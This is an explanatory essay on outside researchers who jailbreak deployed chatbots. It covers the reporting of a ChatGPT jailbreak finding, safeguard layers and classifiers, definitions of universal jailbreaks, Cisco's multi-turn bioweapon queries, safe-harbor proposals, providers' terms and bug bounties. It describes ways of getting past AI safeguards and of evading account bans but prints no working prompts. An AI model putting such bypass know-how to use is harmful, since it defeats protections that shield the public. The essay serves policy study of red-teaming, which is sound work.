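# Adversarial testing of deployed AI models by outside researchers: access terms and disclosure

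## What outside testers do and the rules they work under

Adversarial testing of an AI model means deliberately trying to make the model do what its rules forbid, so that someone can fix the weakness before others exploit it. The provider, the company that runs the model and sets its terms of use, does much of this testing itself. Outside testers also test released models, but they don't work for the provider and it doesn't pay them for the testing. Many providers forbid this outside work in their terms of service and can close the accounts of people who do it, though some of these companies also pay outsiders for reports of certain weaknesses.

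In November 2024 the researcher David Kuszmar found a way to prompt ChatGPT into giving help that its provider, OpenAI, meant it to refuse. He contacted OpenAI, which referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform that takes in vulnerability reports on behalf of companies. The FBI and other US agencies showed no interest, and he and the news site BleepingComputer contacted OpenAI again without success. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the case, Kuszmar then turned to the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that passes vulnerability reports to the companies concerned, and the center managed to reach OpenAI. On January 30, 2025, the center published a note on the finding, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability*.

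While the messages go unanswered, someone in Kuszmar's position must also decide whether to confirm the finding. Confirming it means repeating it, and OpenAI lists "circumventing security or access restrictions" among its grounds for closing an account.

### What the tester is testing

A chatbot on the market consists of a language model and other systems around it. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, monitor for dangerous uses and block them. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, also uses access controls and offline monitoring, which checks for misuse outside the live conversation. Together, these measures are the model's safeguards.

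The layers make it hard to know what a test has shown. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 triggers, Anthropic blocks the request and sends it to a less capable model, so the answer may come from a different model than the one the tester chose. This has already complicated one reported finding. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them.

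Providers can test a model separately from its safeguards, which outside testers mostly cannot do. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of that model, without the classifiers it uses in production. It notes that the results measure only one layer of protection. An outside tester faces all the layers together and often cannot tell which one stopped an attempt. The two kinds of result are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model in the same month.

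Users also don't all get the same combination of model and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who has spent a week sending forbidden requests could well be one of those users, and would then be measuring a more cautious product than a new user gets. Other differences exist from the start. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two forms of a single model. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first.

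Testers can access a model through the provider's website or app, through an application programming interface (API) that lets a program send requests directly, or through another company's product with the model built in. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at the large providers. Developers said they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location to fix a flaw. Most of the reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

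The access route also affects how the provider monitors testers. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, so members of a laboratory who share one account presumably share its warnings too. Anthropic can also put an entire organization on hold while a member's own account remains in good standing.

### The vocabulary

**Red teaming** is testing a system by acting as an adversary would. In computer security, the term refers to testing by groups authorized to attack an organization. AI researchers use it more loosely, for tests done with or without the provider's consent and for many kinds of failure besides break-ins. In July 2026, for example, researchers at the technology company Cisco tried to get information about biological weapons from the major chatbots. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon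 queries, Cisco found* that they got past the safety filters within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88 percent.

A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, but companies differ on which safeguards count. In the Astra system card, OpenAI uses the term for prompts designed to circumvent the model's refusal training, while Anthropic uses it for bypassing safeguards in general. If a prompt gets past the refusal training but a classifier flags it, it is a jailbreak by OpenAI's definition and arguably a failed attempt by Anthropic's.

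Jailbreaks also differ in scope. A narrow jailbreak gets some forbidden help in particular circumstances, such as with an attack on one piece of software. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of forbidden outputs, so the same jailbreak could be used to get both ransomware and a break-in tool. Anthropic holds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and suspects that no provider can yet achieve perfect resistance.

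Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak in different ways. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of released models, counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate exceeds 75 percent in at least one domain of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, was stricter about breadth, requiring a single strategy to draw detailed answers to all eight target questions, which spanned several categories of harm. It was more lenient about each answer, which needed only half the score of one from a model without safeguards. A technique that worked on 80 percent of biology questions and on nothing else would be universal by the leaderboard's definition but not by the other.

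Longpre and colleagues collected earlier definitions for the wider family of problems. A **flaw** is a set of conditions or behaviors that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect has a flaw, even if no attacker is involved. A **vulnerability**, a term from software security, is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers call the same thing a "hazard". The CERT Coordination Center recorded Kuszmar's finding as a vulnerability, although no one had broken into a computer.

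An **incident** is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. If a criminal had used Kuszmar's technique to write malware and infected a hospital with it, that would have been an incident. The inclusion of policy violations is awkward for testers because, read literally, the definition covers any successful test on a live system.

**Good-faith research** is testing that aims to find and fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm. A tester clearly qualifies if she works from her own account, stops once she has shown that a jailbreak works, and reports it privately. HackerOne, which runs reporting programs for other firms, asks in its definition whether the tester uses the results primarily to promote the safety or security of the system or its users. It treats conduct such as withholding a finding until someone pays, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build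 a competing product as suspect. Providers find it hard to tell a tester's purpose from a log, because the same forbidden requests appear there whether a researcher or a criminal typed them.

### Five kinds of tester

Outside testers differ mainly in their relationship to the provider. The arrangements below are typical, but individual agreements vary.

| Tester | Who invites | Who pays | Who controls publication |
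|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The provider | The provider, as salary | The provider |
| Contracted evaluators | The provider | The provider, as a fee | The provider, or both sides under the contract |
| Government institutes | The provider, by agreement with the institute | The public | The institute, within limits it negotiates |
| Bounty hunters | The provider, by open call or by selection | The provider, for each accepted finding | The provider, through the program's rules |
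| Uninvited outsiders | Nobody | An employer, a grant or the tester | The tester |

Staff, contractors and government institutes settle the terms of access and publication before they begin testing. The dispute over outside testing is mainly about bounty hunters and outsiders who test models without an invitation.

A bug bounty pays for reports of flaws within a stated scope and under stated rules, and the scope can be narrow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), describes one that Anthropic set up for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in high-risk domains such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Such a program does not invite reports of narrow jailbreaks or patterns of discrimination, so the same tester can be a bounty hunter on one finding and an uninvited outsider on the next. Kuszmar was an uninvited outsider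 whom OpenAI referred to Bugcrowd, where bounty hunters submit their reports.

In the bounty program behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*, invited participants received API access to the defended model and submitted their attempts with an estimate of the time they had spent. When the researchers added up the testing effort, they counted only users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused by the classifiers, because they thought the others might have joined for purposes other than red teaming.

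Some providers also run access programs for researchers, an arrangement between a contract and a bounty. Klyman and colleagues object that the companies generally choose the participants themselves, which invites favoritism. They also found some programs unresponsive, leaving researchers to wait for an approval that might not come or to test without it and risk losing their accounts.

### Contract, account and law

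Three different things can stop an outside tester or punish one afterward, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The terms of service are a contract that the tester agrees to by opening an account. Klyman and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that the leading companies' terms prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness. To enforce the terms in court, a provider has to prove a breach to the civil standard, roughly more likely than not, and usually has to show some loss if it wants substantial damages. The tester can answer the claim and appeal. The process takes months at least.

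Providers can enforce their rules through users' accounts without going to court. They can warn a user or slow, suspend or close the account, and the decision takes effect immediately. They do this on a scale that courts could not handle. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, compared with the 1.45 million it had reported for the preceding half-year. Users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months of 2026, equal to only about 3.5 percent of bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, roughly one for every ten appeals. These figures don't show how many researchers lost access, because Anthropic does not break them down by reason and also bans accounts for such things as signing up from an unsupported country.

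Banned users appeal to the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic's appeal form can be reached only by logging in to the banned account, and the company warns that replies are slower than usual. OpenAI asks for context about the account's usage and promises an answer "as promptly as possible", but sets no deadline. European law requires platforms to handle some complaints properly, but Anthropic applies those rules only to certain features of its Claude website.

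Public law binds everyone, whether or not they have accepted a provider's terms. In the United States, the most important statutes cover computer hacking and the circumvention of copy protection. A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant has a right of appeal. The government may also decline to prosecute. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, or even submitting it as evidence of a flaw, may be illegal whatever the purpose, and a provider's permission would not change that.

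Because the three work separately, protection against one can leave a tester exposed to another. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* points out that a company that has promised not to sue can still suspend a tester's account or limit the rate of requests. Suspension may harm an academic in the middle of an experiment more than the legal risk does, since a lawsuit is unlikely.

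### Permission and disclosure

All three constraints affect who may test. Who should be told of a finding is a separate question, and it was the one Kuszmar faced, since he already had his result but could not get it to anyone who would act on it. A person can favor wide freedom to test and still want the results kept private until the provider has a fix, or accept tight control over testing but insist that a government body be told of every serious flaw.

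Providers tend to make permission to test depend on how the tester reports findings. Cohere, an AI developer in the survey by Klyman and colleagues, allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" on condition of appropriate disclosure. This arrangement works between one tester and one company, but it works less well for a jailbreak that affects several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive reports do not pass them on by default, so the tester has to notify each provider separately, under that provider's terms.

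## The case for protecting good-faith testers

In March 2024 a group of 23 researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. They released their position paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), with an open letter. More than 350 people signed the letter, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo that three of the researchers addressed to the US Congress that June. Early signatories included journalists, artists and lawyers (ETCentric, *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*).

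The signatories made two requests, which DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes in full. The first was legal protection for good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The second was for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies would not choose their own evaluators and researchers who followed the rules would not lose their accounts. Both requests were modeled on ordinary software, where security researchers already have voluntary promises from many companies, settled customs for reporting and a Justice Department policy against prosecuting them. AI safety researchers had little of this.

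### Why outsiders should be free to test

The argument starts with the number of people a released model affects. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users when Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote. If each user had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about a hundred times a week. Outsiders cannot observe such failures as they could public posts on a social network, because only the user and the provider see a chatbot's answers. To study the answers, a researcher needs an account, which the provider can close. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue that testing before release doesn't remove the need for outside testing, because companies keep changing their products afterward.

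Providers also have reasons not to look for some flaws, or not to publish them, because a finding can bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues accuse social media companies of restricting researchers' access to limit that exposure. Their examples from AI are mostly about copyright. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's license for its Llama 2 model ended a user's access if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. OpenAI, which the *New York Times* had sued over copyright, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

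These examples show companies resisting scrutiny when a finding could cost them money in court. They are weaker evidence of how a provider would respond to reports of jailbreaks that draw out help with weapons or malware, because a provider wants to know about those, even if it would prefer to avoid the publicity.

Many providers already hire outside experts to test their models, but a company that picks its own examiner creates a conflict of interest. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues support this point with research on financial auditors. They also quote a 2023 statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other groups that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". When a company publishes the results of its internal red teaming, outsiders mostly cannot reproduce them.

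Outside researchers also bring skills and numbers that a provider's safety team lacks. The team is small compared with the range of people who use the provider's products, and no team speaks all their languages. By 2024, outside researchers had already found weaknesses that appear in less widely used languages, ways to remove a model's safety training through the provider's own customization service, and gaps in the filters on image generators.

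The most distinctive claim is that bans on jailbreaking deter careful researchers more than malicious users. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues accept that providers wrote the bans with malicious users in mind. But someone planning fraud is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract, while a researcher whose other projects depend on the same account has a lot to lose. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, eight members of the group write that careful people are "discouraged from investigating vulnerabilities exploited by malicious actors".

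Longpre and his co-authors believe that the risk of reprisal also changes what careful researchers study. They gathered from colleagues that some researchers pick milder subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of offensive images. Others share results only with close contacts, or wait to see what happens to the first person who publishes. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers without connections at AI companies fear hurting their chances of working there. This evidence is informal, and he and his co-authors say their sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone who gave up on safety research or never began. They were also arguing for a change that would benefit their own profession. Their account of the incentives is still plausible, though nobody knows how many studies have been lost.

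If this is right, providers are deterring people who would help them, and could stop by changing their policies. The proposal also called for government action, but a company can promise to protect good-faith testers without waiting for a legislature. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) backed the letter partly because inviting reports of harmful flaws gives an organization a chance to build the capacity to fix them over the longer term.

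### The legal safe harbor

Testers worry most about two US laws. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who enters a computer system without authorization or goes beyond the access allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It's unclear how far either law applies to someone who types prompts into a chatbot. A company can remove much of this uncertainty, since it decides what access to authorize and whether to sue.

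Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues drafted wording for this protection. In their draft, the company declares good-faith research "authorized" under the first law, promises not to make a claim under the second, and waives any of its own terms that would forbid the work. It also promises not to threaten legal action. If someone else sues the tester, the company will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith. The signatories of the open letter had asked companies to "indemnify" researchers, which often means covering their losses. The draft doesn't promise any money, so a tester sued by a third party would still have to pay her own lawyer.

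Anyone can qualify for protection, with or without a university post. This principle comes from an earlier proposal for research on social media, in which protection depends on how people behave, not on who they are. The protection covers research on any behavior of the AI system, including outputs that the provider's usage policy forbids. In return, testers must test only the systems the company has listed, report what they find promptly, and then keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or harm other users. If a test exposes someone's personal data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

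Under this arrangement, nobody approves the research in advance. A company that believes a tester broke the rules can still go to court, where the tester would have to justify what she did. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic both offered safe harbors for traditional security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A tester with such a promise is protected only if the company still accepts her good faith after seeing what she found.

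Because a company's promise cannot bind prosecutors, the paper calls on governments to provide clear guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors for tests that may produce illegal material. The draft is also based on American law, so testers elsewhere might need different wording.

### The technical safe harbor

A company that promises not to sue testers can still suspend their accounts, so Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose a second commitment, that the company make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. This commitment is harder to design because a provider deciding whether to suspend an account may have only the requests to judge by, whereas a court can look back at what a tester did with her findings.

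One solution is to let other organizations vouch for testers beforehand. A university or nonprofit would receive its own API keys, authorize its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse that the provider traced to those keys. The University of Michigan played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. A provider might accept only a few friendly partners, so the paper suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot program that shares computing resources with researchers, help draw up the list of approved organizations.

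The other solution is to review suspensions after they happen. In an appendix to the paper, the authors combine this with registration in advance. Suppose that a doctoral student plans to spend three months testing whether a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm to people who write in Swahili. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Before she begins, she files a form with her name, her API key, proof of her affiliation, her timeline and the forbidden subjects that she expects to touch on.
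2. In the second month the provider's monitoring flags her account, and the provider finds her form. If she had not filed one, the provider could simply suspend her.
3. The provider checks whether she belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the flagged requests fit her stated subject and dates, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing early. Requests about ransomware would count against her.
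4. If she passes all the checks and the provider still has concerns, it can suspend her but must give its reasons to her university or supervisor.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who applies written criteria within a set time such as 30 days. The provider can ask the head of her department whether the university stands by the work.

If the appeal shows that the provider penalized good-faith research, the provider must restore the account. Registration also keeps the number of cases manageable, since an independent panel could review only a small fraction of all the appeals a large provider receives.

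This process protects fewer people than the promise not to sue, because it requires a recognized institution. The paper's leading example of an unfair ban is an artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended while he was investigating its copying of existing works. He would presumably fail the first check. The student is better protected, but she can still lose access for 30 days of a three-month study, and the provider may have replaced the model by the time she returns. She has also told the provider what she will be testing and with which key, which is awkward if she wants to measure what ordinary users get.

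### HackerOne's standard text

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the scope somewhat ambiguous. By July 2024 OpenAI was promising on its bug bounty page to protect "model issues research". Several other companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to, according to Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre. In February 2025 the Stanford brief by Klyman and colleagues found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

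On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a text that any of its customers could adopt. The company had offered a similar text for ordinary software, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, since 2022. It lists the memo to Congress and a 2025 proposal on how to report AI flaws among the recommendations behind the new text.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as using an AI system for good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction of "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", subject to the usual conditions of good faith. The older definition covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability". Under the new definition, a tester who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is doing protected research even though she has not broken into anything. The new definition also omits the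 word "solely", which in the older one limits the purposes for which a researcher may access a computer. That should help academics, who usually want to publish their findings as well as get the flaw fixed.

A company that adopts the statement makes three promises:

- It exempts the research from any of its terms that would interfere, "on a limited basis".
- It will not sue the tester or report her for the research, including for bypassing technical protections.
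- If someone else sues her and she asks for help, it will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith, as far as it has the information.

These follow the 2024 draft closely but add a promise not to report testers, which could matter to someone whose logs contain many questions about explosives.

The protection applies only if the adopter owns or controls the AI system and the tester reports the research to the adopter while its program is active. It doesn't cover someone who publishes without reporting. The first condition is a serious limit because so many products run on another company's model. If a shop adopts the statement for a customer service chatbot it built on Claude, its promise not to sue doesn't bind Anthropic, even though a jailbreak of the chatbot may well be a jailbreak of Claude. HackerOne advises testers to ask first when they are unsure whether their plans qualify.

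The statement's biggest omission is protection for the tester's account. It does not mention suspensions, rate limits or appeals. A tester might argue that a company that has exempted her from its terms cannot then ban her for breaking them, but the phrase "on a limited basis" gives the company room to disagree. In the 2024 proposal's terms, HackerOne's statement includes a legal safe harbor but not a technical one.

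The statement also does not specify who settles a dispute over good faith. In its guide for customers, HackerOne agrees with the 2024 paper that a company should not decide this alone. According to the guide, if the company and the tester cannot agree, they should look to best practices and standards, and the company may not withdraw protection retroactively. These principles are sensible, but they are in the guide and not in the promise that the company makes to the tester. HackerOne also explains in the guide that adopting the safe harbor does not change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge on its profile while excluding its main model from the program.

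Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its Gold Standard safe harbor by default for new programs. The launch announcement for the AI version names Anthropic as a customer, but names no company that had adopted it. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bug bounty policy from May 7, 2026, has nothing entered under either safe harbor, although the Anthropic disclosure program that the bounty replaced had the Gold Standard.

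In the same policy, Anthropic makes its own promise not to sue people who, in the company's "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The policy still contains the phrase "final and sole discretion", which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues objected to two years earlier, but Anthropic adds that it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its guidelines. The program covers infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address.

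OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks from the public Safety Bug Bounty that it launched in March 2026, and invites researchers to apply for private programs on particular harms. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes both companies as controlling this work more tightly. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment. A reasonable standard text exists, but there is little sign that it protects people who test the most widely used models.

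### Would attackers claim the protection?

One worry is that criminals would call themselves researchers, but supporters reply that this alone would not protect them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute post, testers have to obey the law and the disclosure rules, and any decision about their eligibility comes afterward. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to write ransomware would have broken the conditions, and the provider could still sue. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre go further and argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks".

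A promise not to sue good-faith testers gives very little to an attacker who expects a court to examine what he did. But the stronger claim, that testing adds no risk, is hard to accept. A researcher can prove that a lock is weak without taking anything from the building, but a successful test of a language model may produce the very instructions that the safeguards were meant to withhold. The tester then has a copy of those instructions, and a later finding that he acted in bad faith does not get them back.

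It works less well for accounts, where time matters. An attacker who had stolen a registered researcher's key, or who held a real university post, might keep access for longer than an ordinary user while the provider checked the form. Making a department answer for the work would deter most impostors, as the 2024 paper says, but perhaps not a determined one. The paper concedes in an appendix that its proposal needs to engage more fully with counterarguments, and that the trade-off between wider testing and misuse "deserve[s] more empirical analysis". It does not estimate how many attackers would try.

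### Would providers have to serve people who break their safeguards?

The promise not to sue creates no such duty, so a provider could adopt HackerOne's statement and still close a tester's account. The objection applies to the technical safe harbor, and its strength depends on what the provider has to switch off.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues are not entirely clear about how much protection testers should get. In one place they write of protecting researchers' accounts from "moderation or suspension". If moderation includes the classifiers that block dangerous answers, registered testers would get a product with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and the provider would have good reason to refuse. Their draft commitment is narrower, since the company would only agree not to penalize the account. The provider could then keep blocking every forbidden request it catches. Testers would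 see only what got past the safeguards, which is also what an attacker would see and what the provider needs to know about.

On that reading, the burden on providers is fairly small for most subjects. If a student gets a chatbot to write insults or give poor medical advice, the provider loses little by letting her continue. Biological weapons are different, because one complete answer could be dangerous and each further attempt might produce another. The paper says that a safe harbor would leave providers' duty to prevent misuse intact, but it does not explain what a provider should do when it can see that a registered account is getting dangerous answers about these weapons. Under the process in the appendix, the provider could suspend the account and explain its decision to the university, but then the people who test for the gravest harms would have the least assurance of keeping their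 access.

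## The case for provider control over testing

When a user starts collecting dangerous answers from a model, the provider has to decide quickly what to do, usually while knowing little about that person. Providers therefore want to limit testing to channels they set up. They think people should ask before attacking a model's safeguards and should expect to lose their accounts if they don't.

Providers make this case in pieces, mostly in policies and posts about particular safeguards. It starts from responsibility, since the company that answers for misuse has a fair claim to decide who may try to cause it. If a criminal uses Claude to write ransomware, the victims will blame Anthropic long before they blame whoever discovered the jailbreak. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for a time in 2026, and no outside tester faces a comparable consequence.

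Providers also can't tell from a prompt why someone is asking. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists activities that it calls high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits and moving through a network after a break-in. Security professionals and criminals both do these things every day. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The company therefore expects to block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it has reason to trust. A jailbreak tester who asks for permission beforehand gives the provider information about her identity and purpose that it couldn't get from her prompts.

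### Why bans count as a safeguard

If perfect resistance to jailbreaks is impossible, as Anthropic suspects, each attempt has some chance of success. Closing accounts limits how many attempts a person can make, so it is another layer of defense.

Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get a particular dangerous answer, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Someone who can try 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10 percent, even though the model and its classifiers are no better.

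Real attempts aren't independent, since a person who gets a refusal can learn from it and change the prompt. This strengthens the argument, because a ban also stops the learning. But once someone has a working jailbreak, they can share it with others, who may succeed on the first try, before a ban can stop them. Closing accounts is therefore most useful while people are still searching for a jailbreak. An exemption for testers, who are also searching, would apply at that stage.

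A provider could make up for weaker enforcement by blocking more requests, but that would block more harmless requests from its other users. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and it set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If it could not remove people who kept probing the classifiers, it might have to widen the margin again, and Claude would refuse to debug code for more programmers.

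OpenAI appears to reason similarly. Its *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among prohibited uses, alongside terrorism and weapons development. According to *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company looks for violations with classifiers, reasoning models and human reviewers, and considers repeat violations when it chooses a penalty. Someone who keeps trying after a warning can expect harsher treatment than someone who tried once, and a thorough test requires persistent attempts.

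The argument is limited because a banned attacker can open another account. In the example above, seven accounts with ten attempts each would bring the chance of success back to about even. Anthropic forbids evading a ban this way, but the rule only helps if the company can detect the people who do it.

The argument is also much stronger against an exemption that anyone could claim than against one for registered testers. A few hundred registered testers, whose dangerous requests the classifiers would still block, would add very little to the number of attempts a large provider already faces.

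### The terms in force in late 2026

The five large American providers all restrict testing in their terms, and each decides which exceptions to allow. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on November 20. Google's (2026) current terms of service date from July 30, and the acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, dates from August 14. Meta last updated its Model API terms, which ConductAtlas also tracks, on August 5.

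| Provider | What it bars | When it allows an exception | Automated access | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bypassing guardrails, "e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection" | With "prior authorization from Anthropic" | No automated creation of accounts | "If we suspect that you may have violated" the policy |
| OpenAI | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | "case-by-case exceptions" for specific partners | No general rule in the usage policies | Where "we reasonably believe it necessary"; users can appeal |
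| Google | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | "as part of our safety and bug testing programs" | Must follow the machine-readable instructions on its web pages | After material or repeated breaches, or harm; users can appeal |
| Meta (Model API) | Attempts to "gain unauthorized access", and whatever a separate use policy prohibits | Where "expressly permitted by Meta" | Through the API, with limits on extracting data | Keeps content to "detect, prevent, and respond to violations" |
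| SpaceXSI | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | For "an official Red Team" or with "official written consent" | Not by "unauthorized automated or non-human means" | "up to suspension or termination" |

Anthropic's policy exempts some security research, but only from its rules on breaking into computers. Under the exemption, people may look for weaknesses in systems that they own, that the owner has authorized them to test, or that fall within an authorized bug bounty or disclosure policy. For example, a hospital's security engineer can use Claude to look for weaknesses in the hospital's own network. To test whether someone could jailbreak Claude itself, she needs Anthropic's prior authorization under a different rule, and the policy doesn't explain how to ask for it. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page, covers only contracts with government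 customers.

Anthropic reassures ordinary users that running into a block is not in itself a violation. In January 2026 it described taking action when "we learn that a user has violated" its policies, but under the November policy, suspicion is enough. Acting on suspicion follows from the argument for bans, since a provider that waits for proof answers more questions in the meantime, but it will also catch some innocent people.

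OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is the broadest restriction of the five because it applies even to testers who bypass no safeguards. If a doctor sends ChatGPT a hundred ordinary questions about drug doses to see how often it gives dangerous advice, she has arguably tested safety without an invitation. The same policy permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", within limits meant to stop people from training rival models, but doesn't explain how a benchmark of medical safety differs from a safety test. The ban also fits poorly with OpenAI's earlier promise, on its bug bounty page, to protect "model issues research".

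Google has the most generous wording for researchers, though not in its main terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows the company to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A tester can't rely on this in advance, because Google only "may" make an exception. She also has more to lose, since Google can delete her whole account, including her email and files. However, Google undertakes to give notice, reasons and a chance to fix the problem where it reasonably can. According to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, account restrictions come after repeated violations.

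In January 2025, when SpaceXSI was still called xAI, testers outside its official red team needed its "official blessing" to circumvent safeguards. They now need written consent. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers and academic institutions to send a detailed request if the license for its downloadable Llama models forbids their plans.

The rules on automation matter because testers often use scripts to send thousands of prompts. Providers' APIs are designed for scripted use, so testers who pay for API access avoid most of the restrictions. Testing the website or app that the public uses is harder. SpaceXSI, for example, forbids unauthorized scripts there. Meta's terms for its earlier Llama API, as recorded by ConductAtlas, likewise limited automated access to official developer tools and other permitted means.

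### The researchers whom Anthropic blocked

Providers can cite at least one case in which researchers themselves appeared to pose a risk. On September 10, 2026, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic had cut off a group of researchers after their behavior raised alarms.

The case supports the narrow point that a provider can't tell from a scientific purpose whether its help is safe. Biologists who study how a disease spreads may need much of the same knowledge as someone who wants to spread it. This matters for the 2024 safe harbor proposal, under which a provider reviewing a flagged account would first check whether its owner belongs to a recognized research institution. An institution can confirm that someone works there, but it may know little about what that person asks a chatbot outside work.

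Still, this is Anthropic's own account of conversations that outsiders can't read, and the headline calls the research only "possible" weapons work. The people involved were reportedly using Claude for their research, not to test its safeguards, so a safe harbor for testers would not have covered them unless they had posed as testers. The case is also slight evidence against the claim that providers can't judge intentions, since Anthropic evidently thought it had seen enough in the group's behavior to act.

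### The channels that providers offer

Paid programs for outside testers are recent. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company in August 2024 had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That month Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak of a safety system it had not yet released.

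Its successor, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is ongoing and offers a higher reward of up to $35,000 for each novel, universal jailbreak that gets detailed and harmful biological information past the company's classifiers. Anthropic reviews researchers' applications as they arrive. Those it accepts receive a list of harmful questions and free access to a version of the service that uses Anthropic's most advanced public model and the same classifiers. They can use this access only for authorized red teaming. Anthropic pays more when the jailbreak produces more detailed and accurate answers.

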